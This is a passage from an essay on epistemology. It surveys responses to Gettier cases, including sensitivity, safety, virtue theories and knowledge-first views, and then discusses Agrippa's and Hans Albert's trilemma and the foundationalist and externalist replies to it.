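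Another question is whether reliability is enough for knowledge when nothing else has gone wrong. Lehrer and Paxson mention Peter Unger's crystal-ball gazer, who is always right but has no evidence that she is and usually believes she is wrong. The simple version of reliabilism counts any belief she does form this way as knowledge. Goldman's 1979 account of justification helps because it also requires that the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief. The gazer, for example, could have considered what is generally known about crystal balls.

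### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick thought that knowledge has to follow the facts. In 1981 he proposed a condition that philosophers now call sensitivity:

If P were false, S would not believe P.

To apply this, one takes the situations most like the actual one in which P is false and asks whether S still believes P. If Smith had had nine coins in his pocket, his conclusion would have been false, but he would still have believed it. His belief is therefore not sensitive, so he does not know it is true.

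Nozick had to account for how the person forms the belief. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe that he was well. Yet she knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick therefore asked whether she would still believe it if he were ill and she used the same method, looking at him. She would not, because she would see that he was ill.

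Whether Henry's belief is sensitive depends on what would have stood there if the barn had not. If it would have been a fake, he would still have believed it was a barn, so he does not know. But Saul Kripke pointed out that the spot might be unsuitable for a fake. In that case Henry's belief is sensitive, although he is just as lucky to be looking at that spot.

In Kripke's better-known objection, all the fakes are green, all the real barns are red, and Henry has no idea that colour matters. He sees a red barn and believes that he is looking at a red barn. This belief is sensitive, because if there had been no red barn there, he would have seen a green fake or nothing and would not have held it. But his belief that he is looking at a barn is not sensitive, because a green fake would have fooled him. If sensitivity determines whether he knows, Henry knows that he is looking at a red barn but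 does not know that he is looking at a barn.

Here the deduction principle, applied to knowledge, fails in one of the easiest inferences. It fails because the test uses different situations for different beliefs. If P entails Q, then P is false in every situation in which Q is false. But Q may still be true in the nearest situation in which P is false, and S may notice when P becomes false but not when Q does.

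The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of George, who can see and use his hands. If he had lost them in an accident, he would have noticed, so he can know that he has hands. But if he were handless and a demon had deceived him into thinking he had hands, he would still believe that he was not being deceived in this way. By this reasoning, George knows that he has hands but does not know that he is not the demon's handless victim. Keith DeRose calls such statements "abominable conjunctions".

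Nozick accepted that knowledge does not always carry over by deduction, and he thought this explained why sceptical arguments are hard to answer although people know plenty of ordinary things. The idea that knowledge can fail to carry over has some appeal when the conclusion is about demons or Dretske's painted mules, but almost none when someone deduces "that is a barn" from "that is a red barn". Most epistemologists today reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge.

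### Safety

In 1999 Ernest Sosa turned Nozick's condition around. His safety condition, stated in terms of possible situations, is:

In all nearby situations in which S believes P, P is true.

Loosely, S's belief is safe if S could not easily have been wrong. Smith could easily have had nine coins, so his belief is not safe. George is in no danger from demons, so his belief that he is not a demon's victim is safe even though it is not sensitive. Safety therefore avoids the abominable conjunctions. It also fits the deduction principle much better than sensitivity does, because someone who could not easily have been wrong about P, and who believes Q only because they deduced it from P, could not easily have been wrong about Q either.

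Henry believes that one particular building is a barn. If that building could not easily have been a fake, there is no nearby situation in which he holds the same belief and is wrong. Duncan Pritchard's version avoids this problem by considering all the beliefs a person would form in the same way about the matter in question. Henry could easily have looked at the next building and falsely believed that it was a barn, so on this version he does not know that the building he sees is a barn.

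Safety appeals to philosophers because it seems to capture what is wrong with luck. The view that a merely lucky true belief is not knowledge is very widespread, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell, Lehrer and Marshall Swain in support of it. But some luck is compatible with knowledge. A person who wins an encyclopaedia in a raffle can know what they learned from it, though they were lucky to get the book. Philosophers who want to rule out luck therefore have to specify which kind they mean, and safety is one attempt to do this.

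Juan Comesaña argued that knowledge need not be safe, meaning that someone can know something even if they could easily have been wrong. In his example, the host of a Halloween party has asked Judy to give every guest the same directions, which are correct. But the host doesn't want Michael to find the party, so if Judy sees Michael, the party will move elsewhere. One guest, who nearly came convincingly disguised as Michael, gets the directions and seems to know where the party is. If he had worn the disguise, Judy would have given him the same directions, but the party would have moved and he would have been wrong about where it was.

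A defender of safety can say that this possibility is not near enough to count. That may be correct, but "nearby" then needs a clearer meaning. Timothy Williamson, who accepts safety as a requirement, concedes that one may have to decide whether a person knows before deciding whether the belief is safe. If so, safety may describe knowledge correctly but cannot be part of its definition.

Pritchard's own example shows that safety is not sufficient either. Temp reads the temperature of his room from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading changes at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches it. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his beliefs are true thanks to the helper and not to any skill of his own. Pritchard concluded that knowledge requires both safety and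 some contribution from the person's abilities.

### Truth through ability

Sosa later made ability the centre of his theory. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate (it hits the target), adroit (it shows the archer's skill) or apt (it hits the target because of the archer's skill). A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. A gust of wind might blow a skilful shot off course and a second gust blow it back. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief:

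S knows P if and only if S's belief that P is true because of S's cognitive ability.

This account handles Smith's case well. His reasoning is skilful. The president's misleading assurance corresponds to the first gust of wind, and the coins in Smith's own pocket to the second. Smith formed his true belief competently, but his competence does not explain why it is true.

It also escapes Zagzebski's recipe, because a skilful false belief that luck turns into a true one is not true because of the skill.

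Henry is the difficult case. He has good eyesight, he uses it on a real barn, and he gets the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways to respond:

- Henry loses his ability to recognise barns when he enters the district. John Greco takes roughly this view, because he thinks abilities are relative to an environment.
- Henry keeps the ability, but his belief is true mainly because he was lucky in which building he looked at.
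- Henry knows. This is Sosa's own response. He adds that Henry lacks a better state, "reflective knowledge", and that this is why people hesitate.

An archer who hits the target on a calm day has made an apt shot, even if there were gusts on every other day that week. I find it hard to see why Henry's case should be judged differently, and Sosa's answer seems the most consistent of the three. It is also easier to accept here than it would be in Smith's case, because people's intuitions about the barns differ, as Turri notes in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*.

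Jennifer Lackey's objection concerns testimony. A visitor arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city well and directs him perfectly. The visitor now seems to know where the tower is, but the credit for his true belief belongs almost entirely to the passer-by.

One reply is that the visitor used some ability, since he would not have asked a toddler or believed an absurd answer, and so he deserves part of the credit. But Temp also uses some ability when he reads the thermometer, as does Smith when he counts coins. If a small contribution is enough for the visitor to have knowledge, virtue theorists have to explain why it is not enough for Temp and Smith. They can reply that the visitor's belief is true because he trusted someone who knew, while nobody in Smith's story passes on knowledge that the man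 who gets the job has ten coins. This is a real difference, but it explains the visitor's knowledge partly by appeal to someone else's knowledge.

### Knowledge first

Williamson thinks the search for a definition of knowledge was a mistake. Few concepts have been successfully defined in simpler terms, and he sees no reason to expect knowledge to be an exception. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he proposed using knowledge to explain other things, such as evidence, rather than the reverse.

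Knowledge requires belief, but it does not follow that knowledge consists of belief plus something else. Williamson compares this with colour. Everything red is coloured, but the only thing that can be added to being coloured to get being red seems to be "being red" itself. Knowledge may likewise require truth, belief and justification, with no further ingredient that turns the three into knowledge.

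Williamson calls knowledge the most general factive mental state, meaning a state that a person can be in only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both factive, and on his view both are ways of knowing. He also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what the person knows. Smith's evidence therefore includes the fact that the president said Jones would get the job, but it does not include that Jones will get the job, since this is false.

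Williamson's approach doesn't explain why Smith lacks knowledge. Williamson doesn't consider this an objection, because he never promised a test for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there is no very direct argument for his approach, and that the case for it depends on how well it explains other matters. The approach does explain well why so many definitions of knowledge failed. Another explanation is that epistemologists were fitting their definitions to intuitions they should have doubted.

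### A simple theory against an intuition

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, defends this second explanation. He agrees that Smith does not seem to know, but denies that this settles the matter, because what seems true can be false. Philosophers accept this in ethics. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, which sometimes implies that it is right to punish an innocent person. Few philosophers think this implication instantly refutes utilitarianism, even if they count it against the theory.

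Weatherson proposes to judge a theory on four points:

1. how few intuitions about cases it contradicts, and how strong they are,
2. whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences,
3. whether it picks out something theoretically important, and explains it in terms that are important too, and
4. how simple it is.

People once classified whales as fish because they live in the sea. Weatherson thinks that those who said "whales are fish" were saying something false, rather than something true in their own sense of "fish", because the word referred to a more important category than they realised. Following David Lewis, he holds that a word refers to the category with the best balance of fitting how people use the word and being natural, meaning that its members are alike in ways that matter. The JTB account does badly on the first of his four points. If it does well enough on the other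 three, "knows" may mean "truly and justifiably believes", even though almost everyone thinks that Smith doesn't know.

Weatherson also argues that "knows" probably has a short definition. Some words, like "game", seem to have none, and counterexamples to definitions of "game" are usually games that the definition leaves out. Counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are nearly always cases that meet the definition but don't seem to be knowledge.

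Weatherson does not claim to have shown that the justified true belief (JTB) account of knowledge is correct, and calls that possible "although perhaps not likely". He reports an objection from Peter Klein, his most important critic, and finds it at least initially compelling. According to Klein, Gettier cases suggest that there are two very different ways to have a justified true belief, one in which the justification is connected with the truth and one in which the two come together by coincidence. If so, justified true belief is a mixture of two things, like "fish and whales", rather than a natural category.

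I would add two more objections to Weatherson's defense of the JTB account. First, Weatherson says that a counterexample hurts a theory less if the theory can explain why people have the wrong intuition. H. P. Grice had such an explanation when he argued that scratching one's head is a voluntary action. Calling it voluntary sounds odd only because people rarely call an action voluntary unless it is suspect in some way. Weatherson gives no comparable explanation of why Smith seems not to know. Second, the JTB account is not the only simple theory. "True because of ability" is just as short, and it agrees with the usual intuition that Smith doesn't know.

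### Lucky knowledge and mere true belief

Stephen Hetherington has defended the JTB account more directly. In work from 1998 and 2001, he agreed that Smith is lucky, but argued that Smith has knowledge by luck. On his view, Smith nearly had a false belief, and so nearly lacked knowledge, but he still knows, just as a runner who nearly loses a race still wins it. Hetherington describes Smith's knowledge as poor in quality because it is much less secure than knowledge usually is.

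Most epistemologists find this a strange way to talk. Hetherington can reply that it sounds strange because such knowledge is so rare. A more serious problem is that people seem to be bothered because Smith's reasons have nothing to do with why he is right, and Hetherington's account does not make that any less odd. They do not seem to be bothered by how close Smith came to not knowing, since nobody minds that the raffle winner also came close to not knowing what was in the encyclopaedia.

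In his 2016 book *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hetherington no longer mainly targets the intuition itself, but the step from it to the conclusion that the JTB account is defective. He also argues that none of the standard solutions has succeeded, because they share mistakes about fallibility and about what could easily have happened.

Crispin Sartwell went further in the early 1990s and argued that knowledge is just true belief. He thought that when people inquire into something, their goal is to know it, which means finding the truth. Justification is a means of reaching this goal and of checking that one has reached it, so he did not count it as part of knowledge. On this view Smith and Henry both have knowledge, and there is no Gettier problem to solve.

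The obvious objection to Sartwell's view that knowledge is just true belief is that lucky guesses would be knowledge. Sartwell answered that a guess is not normally a belief, because believing something requires a serious commitment that people rarely make without reasons. But it seems possible for a man to toss a coin and be convinced, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, Sartwell has to say that the man knew it would. This is much harder to accept than the claim that Smith knows, because Smith at least has good evidence.

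Some philosophers defend the JTB account in more modest ways that don't conflict with Gettier's conclusion. McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, accepts that Gettier cases are possible but thinks the account is still a good theory for most practical purposes, since such cases are rare if they happen at all. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that inquirers have no great reason to care about knowledge if it has to exclude Gettier cases.

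### How the responses compare

The table shows the results of applying the responses to four cases, assuming that the stopped clock had a good record, that none of the beliefs is basic in Lehrer and Paxson's sense, and that the hidden dog in James's case could easily have been somewhere else. "Yes" means that the person knows. Williamson's approach is missing because it provides no separate test to apply.

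| Response | Ten coins | Stopped clock | Robot dog | Fake barns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false premises, conscious inferences only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No false premises, tacit assumptions included | No | No | No | Depends on what Henry assumes |
| No undefeated defeaters | No | No | No | No |
| Causal theory | No | No | No | Yes |
| Simple reliabilism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity | No | No | No | Depends on what would have replaced the barn |
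| Safety, Pritchard's version | No | No | No | No |
| Ability, Sosa | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ability, Greco | No | No | No | No |
| JTB account unchanged, or true belief alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

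## The trilemma, from Agrippa to Hans Albert

The trilemma begins with a request for reasons. Smith believes that Jones will get the job because the president said so. Someone can ask why he believes that the president is telling the truth, and whatever he answers, they can ask why he believes that too.

### Agrippa's five modes

The best-known ancient statement of the problem comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek doctor and sceptic who wrote around 200 CE. He reports five "modes", or ways of getting someone to suspend judgement, which another ancient author attributes to a sceptic called Agrippa. Burns (2020), in *Agrippa's trilemma*, describes them as moves in a debate. The sceptic's opponent makes a claim, and the sceptic can respond by appealing to:

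- **Discrepancy:** people disagree about the matter and have never settled it.
- **Regress:** the opponent's proof needs a further proof, which needs another, and so on.
- **Relativity:** the opponent is only reporting how things appear to them.
- **Hypothesis:** the opponent is assuming something without proof.
- **Circularity:** the opponent's proof relies on the claim in dispute.

The historian of philosophy Jonathan Barnes showed how regress, hypothesis and circularity work together. Suppose someone claims that P, and a sceptic asks why. If the claimant has no reason, they are merely assuming P. If their reason is something they have already claimed, they are arguing in a circle. If it is something new, the sceptic asks why they believe that, and if they always give a new reason, they face an endless regress.

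Sextus only needs his opponent to believe that assumptions, circles and regresses are bad ways to support a claim, and he does not have to believe it himself.

### Aristotle's regress argument

Aristotle discussed almost the same problem about four centuries before Agrippa, in the *Posterior Analytics*. He reports that some people thought scientific knowledge was impossible. They argued that one can know something only by proving it from premises one knows. The proofs must then either go back forever, which nobody can complete, or stop at premises that nobody has proved and so nobody knows. Others agreed that knowledge requires proof but thought that everything could be proved, because proofs can go in a circle.

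Aristotle rejected both views. He argued that a proof cannot be circular, because its premises have to be better known than its conclusion, and nothing can be better known than itself. A circular proof also shows only that if P is true, then P is true. He concluded that people must know some first principles without proof.

Aristotle and Agrippa considered the same three possibilities. Aristotle concluded that not all knowledge comes from proof, while the sceptics used these possibilities to get people to suspend judgement.

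### Albert's *Treatise on Critical Reason*

Hans Albert (1921–2023) set out his version of the trilemma in his 1968 book *Treatise on Critical Reason*. He had once held the kind of view he attacked there. Albert (2025) recalls in *Moje verze kritického racionalismu* that after the Second World War he accepted the philosophy of Hugo Dingler, who defended final justification for all scientific statements. By 1968 he was a follower of Karl Popper.

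Albert's starting point was a rule that he found throughout traditional philosophy, which Paitlová (2025), in *Hans Albert a kritická racionalita*, quotes. It tells people always to look for a sufficient justification for everything they believe. But if everything needs a justification, so do the statements that provide it. Albert thought this left three options:

1. an infinite regress, which nobody can carry out in practice and which therefore provides no secure foundation,
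2. a logical circle, which relies on statements that themselves needed justification and so provides no secure foundation either, or
3. breaking off at some point, which is always possible but means arbitrarily suspending the rule.

Albert called the third option dogmatism, even when the stopping point seems self-evident. His examples include Descartes, who stopped at "I think, therefore I am". Albert compared stopping this way to ending a chain of causes by saying that something caused itself.

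The rule is a version of the principle of sufficient reason, which philosophers associate with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Leibniz's principle is about the world and holds that nothing is the case without a sufficient reason, while Albert's rule is about what people should be able to justify. The first does not imply the second. A coin may have landed heads because of exactly how someone tossed it, even if nobody can say how they tossed it. So someone can accept that every fact has an explanation and still deny that every belief needs a justification.

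Siebel, in a review also called *Traktat über kritische Vernunft*, points out that Albert takes "sufficient" to mean "perfect". In everyday life, a timetable is sufficient reason to believe that a train leaves at nine, whether or not the passenger can justify trusting timetables. Albert could reply that his targets were philosophers who wanted certainty and did demand perfect justification, but then his argument applies only to people who share that demand.

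### The Baron, Fries and Popper

In one of the eighteenth-century tall tales about him, Baron Münchhausen pulls himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own pigtail. According to *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita* (Havlík, 2025), Albert did not specify in the *Treatise* which of the Baron's adventures he had in mind, but he mentioned the pigtail in a later book.

Popper had discussed a similar trilemma in the 1930s, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, and attributed it to the early nineteenth-century German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries. In Popper's version, scientists can accept statements dogmatically, justify them by further statements without end, or base them on sense experience. Fries chose the third option. Popper rejected it because he thought that an experience can lead someone to accept a statement but can no more justify it than thumping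 the table can.

Unlike this list, Albert's includes circles and treats stopping at experience as a kind of dogmatism. The second difference matters more because it removes the option that Fries thought was the solution. Havlík finds it strange that Albert mentions Fries only in a footnote and never discusses Popper's version, although Albert dedicated the book to Popper.

### Why there are only three possibilities

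The trilemma has a purely logical core. All of a person's beliefs can be drawn as a directed graph, a diagram in which each belief is a point and an arrow runs from one belief to another whenever the first helps support the second. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) states that every directed graph contains a point with no arrow leading to it, a loop, or an endless path of different points.

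To prove this for beliefs, start with any belief and follow the arrows backwards:

1. If no other belief supports it, the chain stops.
2. If another belief does, move to that one. If it has already appeared in the chain, the chain has looped.
3. If it is new, repeat the first two steps with it.

If the chain never stops and never loops, every step adds a new belief, so the chain is endless. There is no fourth possibility.

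Miao's proof instead assumes that if no path is endless, there must be a longest one. This is true of finite graphs but not of all infinite ones. An infinite graph could contain a path with one arrow, another with two, another with three and so on, so that every path is finite but none is the longest. A proof that goes back one step at a time avoids this problem.

Most beliefs depend on several others, so the chain branches, and the branches can end in different ways. Lena's belief that her parcel is on her doorstep depends on the courier firm's message and on her trust in the firm. The first branch might stop at her seeing the words on her phone. The second might loop, if she trusts the firm because its records show few mistakes and trusts the records because they come from the firm.

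The proof uses nothing specific to justification, so it also works for other relations. If you trace a person's mother, her mother and so on, the series must also stop, loop or go on forever, but this doesn't show that people don't have mothers. A sceptic about justification must argue separately that each of the three outcomes is bad.

"The chain stops" also covers very different cases. A belief that no other belief supports might be a wild guess, or it might be the belief that it is raining, held by someone who is getting wet. Getting wet is an experience, not a belief, so it does not appear in the diagram. Albert answered that one can ask for a justification of anything outside language too (quoted by his critic Apel, 1975, in *El problema de la fundamentación última filosófica*). But it isn't obvious that a feeling of wetness needs a justification.

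### Three different conclusions

People use the trilemma to argue for at least three conclusions, and each needs a different extra premise.

| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| Nobody can prove a claim and also prove every premise they used | A proof has a finite number of steps and does not assume what it proves |
| Nobody can be certain of anything | Only a complete proof could provide certainty, so no stopping point is certain by itself |
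| No belief is justified at all | Only another justified belief can justify a belief, and neither circles nor endless chains can do so |

The first conclusion is hard to deny, and Aristotle accepted it. In geometry, for example, mathematicians prove theorems from unproved axioms.

Descartes would have rejected the extra premise for the second conclusion, because he thought his own existence was certain without proof. Albert held that one can in principle doubt anything. Fallibilists can accept this conclusion fairly easily, since they already think justified beliefs can be false.

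The third conclusion is much stronger. I. T. Oakley defended it in 1976, arguing that no belief is justified "even to the most minimal degree". Albert's reasons for rejecting the regress and the circle do not support a conclusion this strong, because he objects only that they provide no *secure* foundation, and an insecure foundation can still give some support.

Burns offers an argument, partly taken from Barnes, that could fill this gap. If one person may assume P, another may assume that P is false. The same is true of circles and endless chains. Someone can say that P is true because Thor says so, that Odin vouches for Thor, that Loki vouches for Odin, and so on forever. Someone else can build an identical chain for the opposite claim, and neither chain seems to give a reason to prefer one side.

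This shows that the shape of a chain of reasons cannot justify a belief by itself, though two chains of the same shape may still differ in quality. Suppose one person looks out of the window and believes that it is raining, while another keeps their eyes shut and believes that it isn't. Both chains may end immediately, but most people would say that the first person has the better reason. Foundationalists therefore deny that only beliefs can justify beliefs, while coherentists defend certain kinds of mutual support and infinitists defend certain kinds of endless chains.

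### Criticism instead of justification

Albert's solution was to give up the demand for justification. He wanted people to propose solutions to problems, look for ways they might fail, and compare them with alternatives. This is critical rationalism, which he took over from Popper. Paitlová identifies three principles behind his version: people can know reality at least to some extent, they can be wrong about anything, and they can revise any belief. Albert thought that anyone can make themselves certain of something by protecting it from criticism, but that such certainty is worthless for understanding reality.

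Albert applied the same method to ethics. He suggested treating basic moral principles as hypotheses that people can criticise, for example by showing that nobody can do what a principle requires.

Critical rationalists still have to accept some statements without testing them further. To test a theory about the boiling point of water, for example, someone has to accept a thermometer reading. Popper admitted that such statements are dogmas in a sense, but he considered them harmless because scientists can test them further if needed and do not claim to have justified them.

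Siebel objects that criticism needs a standard, such as explanatory power, which Albert mentions. If Albert gives a reason to prefer theories that explain more, the trilemma starts again, and if he doesn't, his standard is just a decision.

Popper once admitted that his rationalism rested on an irrational faith in reason. His student William Bartley thought this concession was unnecessary, because a rationalist can keep rationalism itself open to criticism. Albert agreed, and treated the principle of justification and the principle of criticism as two hypotheses to compare.

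This is a good answer to the charge of dogmatism, but it leaves the harder question of whether surviving tests gives us a reason to rely on a theory. Suppose engineers can design a bridge using a theory that has survived many severe tests or one that nobody has tested. If the tests give them a reason to rely on the first theory, this looks like ordinary fallible justification, and Albert has given up only certainty. If they don't, it is unclear why the engineers should prefer that theory.

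### Apel's objection

Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who debated with Albert for years, agreed that nobody can deduce everything from something else and that one person's feeling of certainty does not establish a claim for everyone. But he objected that Albert considered only how statements follow from other statements and ignored the people who assert and question them.

People who doubt something have to take other things for granted. For example, someone who wonders whether a banknote is fake assumes that there are real banknotes. Apel found this idea in Ludwig Wittgenstein and Charles Peirce, but he recognised that it does not refute fallibilism, because people who cannot doubt everything at once may still be able to doubt each thing in turn.

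He therefore looked for assumptions that people make whenever they argue about anything. Such an assumption has two features:

1. Nobody can deny it without contradicting themselves by doing so.
2. Nobody can deduce it from other claims without already presupposing it.

Apel's main example is "I exist". Denying it is not contradictory in the way that "it is raining and not raining" is, but anyone who asserts "I do not exist" shows it to be false by asserting it. Nobody can prove their existence from the fact that they think without already assuming that they exist, since a fictional character such as Hamlet also thinks. Apel does not consider the need to presuppose such a claim a defect, because nobody can coherently reject the claim either, so ending a justification there is not arbitrary.

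According to Navia (2005), in *Primer análisis del problema de la fundamentación última filosófica*, Apel thought that arguing also presupposes some basic rules of logic, a real world, certain rules of communication, a community of speakers, and the idea of an unlimited community whose members could check any claim. Aristotle had defended the principle of non-contradiction in a similar way, arguing that an opponent who says anything meaningful already relies on it, and that one who says nothing is no better than a plant.

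Albert compared Apel to the Baron with his pigtail, although he granted that Apel, unlike the Baron, was not trying to deceive anyone. Havlík explains that Albert saw this kind of reflection on arguing as only a way to protect favoured principles from criticism, and therefore as another form of dogmatism.

This reply is too hasty, at least for logic. Bartley himself conceded that people cannot test logic, because they need it to criticise anything. Apel used this concession against the critical rationalists.

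But Apel's argument does not work equally well for everything on his list. Asserting "I exist" guarantees that it is true, whereas assuming that other people could check one's claims does not guarantee that they could, even if everyone who argues has to assume it. Very little follows from these presuppositions, either. Lena can't work out from the rules of argument whether her parcel has arrived. Apel gives good reason to think that not every stopping point is arbitrary, but he doesn't show how ordinary beliefs are justified.

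### Does the trilemma undermine itself?

Apel also argued that fallibilism leads to a paradox like the liar's "this statement is false". He claimed that if the principle that every belief is fallible is itself fallible, then in that respect it is not fallible. Albert dismissed this as unfounded, and he was right. If the principle could be wrong, it follows only that there could be an infallible belief, not that there is one. Similarly, a sign that reads "signs in this building may be out of date" may itself be out of date without paradox.

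The weaker conclusions of the trilemma don't undermine themselves either. The argument that nobody can prove all their premises has unproved premises itself, as its conclusion implies. And someone can believe that nothing is certain without being certain of it.

The claim that no belief is justified is different, because if it is true, nobody is justified in believing it. Burns distinguishes three things that "self-refuting" might mean here:

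- The claim implies that it is false.
- Believing the claim makes it false, as with "I do not exist".
- If the claim is true, nobody has a reason to believe it.

He argues that "there is ultimately no reason to believe anything" is self-refuting only in the third sense, which makes the claim awkward to defend but does not show that it is false.

The claim that everyone should suspend judgement about everything is more of a problem, because anyone who believes it disobeys it. Burns replies on behalf of sceptics that they need not believe it. They can go along with how things seem to them in everyday life without judging that anything is true.

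Sextus's way of arguing is harder to turn against him, because he borrows his standards from his opponents. Suppose they think that some beliefs are justified, that only other justified beliefs can justify them, and that circular or endless chains of beliefs can't. These views are inconsistent, whatever the sceptic believes. His opponents have to give one of them up, and pointing out that the sceptic can't consistently believe his own conclusion doesn't help them decide which.

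## Philosophical responses to the trilemma

The trilemma's strongest conclusion, that no belief is justified, depends on the premises that only a justified belief can justify another and that neither circular nor endless chains of beliefs can justify a belief. Anyone who thinks some beliefs are justified has to reject at least one of these premises.

Suppose Nadia looks at her kitchen table and comes to believe there is a cup on it. Philosophers have explained in several ways why her belief is justified.

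| Response | Why Nadia's belief is justified | What its supporters deny |
|---|---|---|
| Foundationalism | She has a visual experience of a cup | That only beliefs can justify beliefs |
| Externalism | Her eyesight is reliable, whether or not she knows it | That only beliefs can justify beliefs |
| Coherentism | It fits with the rest of what she believes | That mutual support cannot justify |
| Infinitism | An endless series of reasons is available to her | That endless chains cannot justify |
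| Default and hinge views | She has no reason to doubt it, and her background assumptions need no prior support | That every commitment needs support from a justified belief |

Externalists who answer the trilemma this way also think chains of reasons end, so they are foundationalists in a broad sense. Traditional foundationalists, unlike them, want the chain to end in something the believer is aware of.

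### Foundationalism

Foundationalists accept that a chain of reasons cannot end in an unjustified belief (Bonjour, 1978, *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*). They think it can end in a basic belief, which is justified without needing support from other beliefs.

Basic beliefs need not be certain. Smithies (2014), in *Can Foundationalism Solve the Regress Problem?*, explains that foundationalism concerns the source of justification, not its strength. Nadia's belief could be basic and still false, for example if the cup is a very good hologram.

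Classical foundationalists think that experience directly justifies only beliefs about one's own mind, such as "I seem to see a cup". On their view, Nadia's belief that there is a cup also needs a premise, such as that her experience is generally reliable. Moderate foundationalists think that her belief about the cup can itself be basic. They point out that she doesn't seem to make any inference, and that a toddler who sees a cup could not reason this way. Smithies finds these arguments inconclusive, partly because people can make inferences unconsciously. But classical foundationalists still have to explain how Nadia could be justified in thinking her experience reliable if she starts only from beliefs about her own mind.

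James Pryor and Michael Huemer are well-known defenders of the moderate view. Steup's *Benign Infinity* quotes both as holding that if it seems to someone that P, this alone gives them some justification for believing P. Other information can cancel that justification. If Nadia knew she had a brain lesion that made her hallucinate cups, the look of a cup would no longer justify her belief. But she does not have to show she has no lesion before she can trust what she sees.

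Nadia can imagine a cup on the table, or wish for one, without having any reason to think it is there. According to Steup, an experience can give her a reason because it presents its content as true, while imagining and wishing do not.

Susanna Siegel has raised a difficulty for this view with an example. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his ordinary expression look angry to her. If how things look always gives some justification, her groundless belief has produced its own evidence. Pryor and Huemer can say that Jill is reasonable, given how Jack looks to her, but it seems wrong that her prejudice should give her more justification for thinking he is angry.

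### Sellars's dilemma

In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the "myth of the given", the idea that experience can give people knowledge that does not depend on anything else they know. Philosophers usually present his objection as a dilemma. Bonjour stated the dilemma clearly, but claimed only to suspect that something like it was "lurking somewhere" in Sellars's essay.

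Nadia's experience either represents the world as being a certain way or it does not:

- **If it represents that there is a cup on the table,** it could be wrong. Nadia then seems to need a reason to accept what it represents, just as she would for a belief.
- **If it represents nothing,** it is just a feeling or a pattern of colours. It does not need justification, but it also gives her no reason to believe in a cup rather than a potato.

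Pryor and Huemer accept that experiences represent the world but deny that experiences need justification. Bonjour thought this was impossible, because a state can justify a belief only by making a claim about the world, and any state that makes such a claim needs justification itself. He considered it cheating to invent a state that justifies beliefs but needs no justification. One could just as easily end a regress of causes by inventing "semi-events" that cause other events but need no cause.

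However, there is a good reason to treat beliefs and experiences differently. People can reconsider a belief and give it up, but they usually can't do this with an experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. That person would be unreasonable to keep believing that the lines are unequal, but not to keep seeing them that way. Bonjour himself thought that justification is fundamentally a matter of being responsible about what one accepts. Nadia can be irresponsible in accepting that there is a cup on the table, but hardly in having the table look that way to her.

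### The demand for a reason to trust the foundation

Sellars also argued that an observation counts as knowledge only if the observer recognises that such observations are reliable. Bonjour built a more general argument on a similar idea. Suppose Nadia's belief is basic because it has some feature F, such as coming from a clear visual experience. F must have something to do with truth, or there would be no point in preferring beliefs that have it. So an argument of this form must be available:

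1. Nadia's belief has feature F.
2. Beliefs with feature F are highly likely to be true.
3. Therefore, Nadia's belief is highly likely to be true.

Bonjour holds that Nadia must herself be justified in believing both premises. She cannot know both by pure thought, because nobody can work out that way that there is probably a cup on a particular table. Her belief about the cup therefore depends on at least one other belief about the world, so it is not basic. The same reasoning applies to any supposedly basic belief about the world.

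The standard reply, which Smithies quotes from Pryor, is that Bonjour confuses two levels of belief. Nadia may need to know about F to be justified in believing that *her belief is justified*, but it does not follow that she needs this knowledge to be justified in believing that there is a cup.

Bonjour's requirement also seems to rule out too much. Steup points out that if every justified belief needs support from a justified belief about its reliability, that second belief needs a third, and so on without end. Most people have no beliefs of this kind about what they see, and small children may be unable to form them. Bonjour hoped to avoid scepticism by denying that justification is linear, but he admitted that scepticism might be the only rational option.

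Steup proposes a compromise in which Nadia needs *evidence* that her experience is trustworthy but does not need to have formed any beliefs about it. She is aware that she sees the cup clearly, and she remembers that what she sees clearly is nearly always there. She can mention both if asked. Her belief about the cup can then be basic, since no other belief supports it, and she still has a reason to trust her eyes. But this makes it hard for a toddler with few such memories to have justified beliefs.

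Smithies adds that a belief can have two justifications, each sufficient on its own. Even if Nadia can always also argue from the reliability of her eyesight, her experience might be enough without that argument, just as one reliable witness can be enough to establish a fact when a second is available.

### Externalism

Externalists think Nadia needs a reliable connection with the facts, not an argument that she has one. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared a person with such a connection to a good thermometer. Nadia's belief matches what is on the table because of how her eyes and brain work, just as a thermometer's reading matches the temperature because of how the thermometer works. The chain of reasons ends because the reliability of her eyesight is a fact about her and not another belief.

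Bonjour accepts that this avoids the regress but doubts that it solves the problem. Someone who knew how reliable Nadia is could learn about the table by asking her what she believes, just as they could learn the temperature from a thermometer. This gives that person a reason to believe there is a cup, but Bonjour objects that it gives Nadia none.

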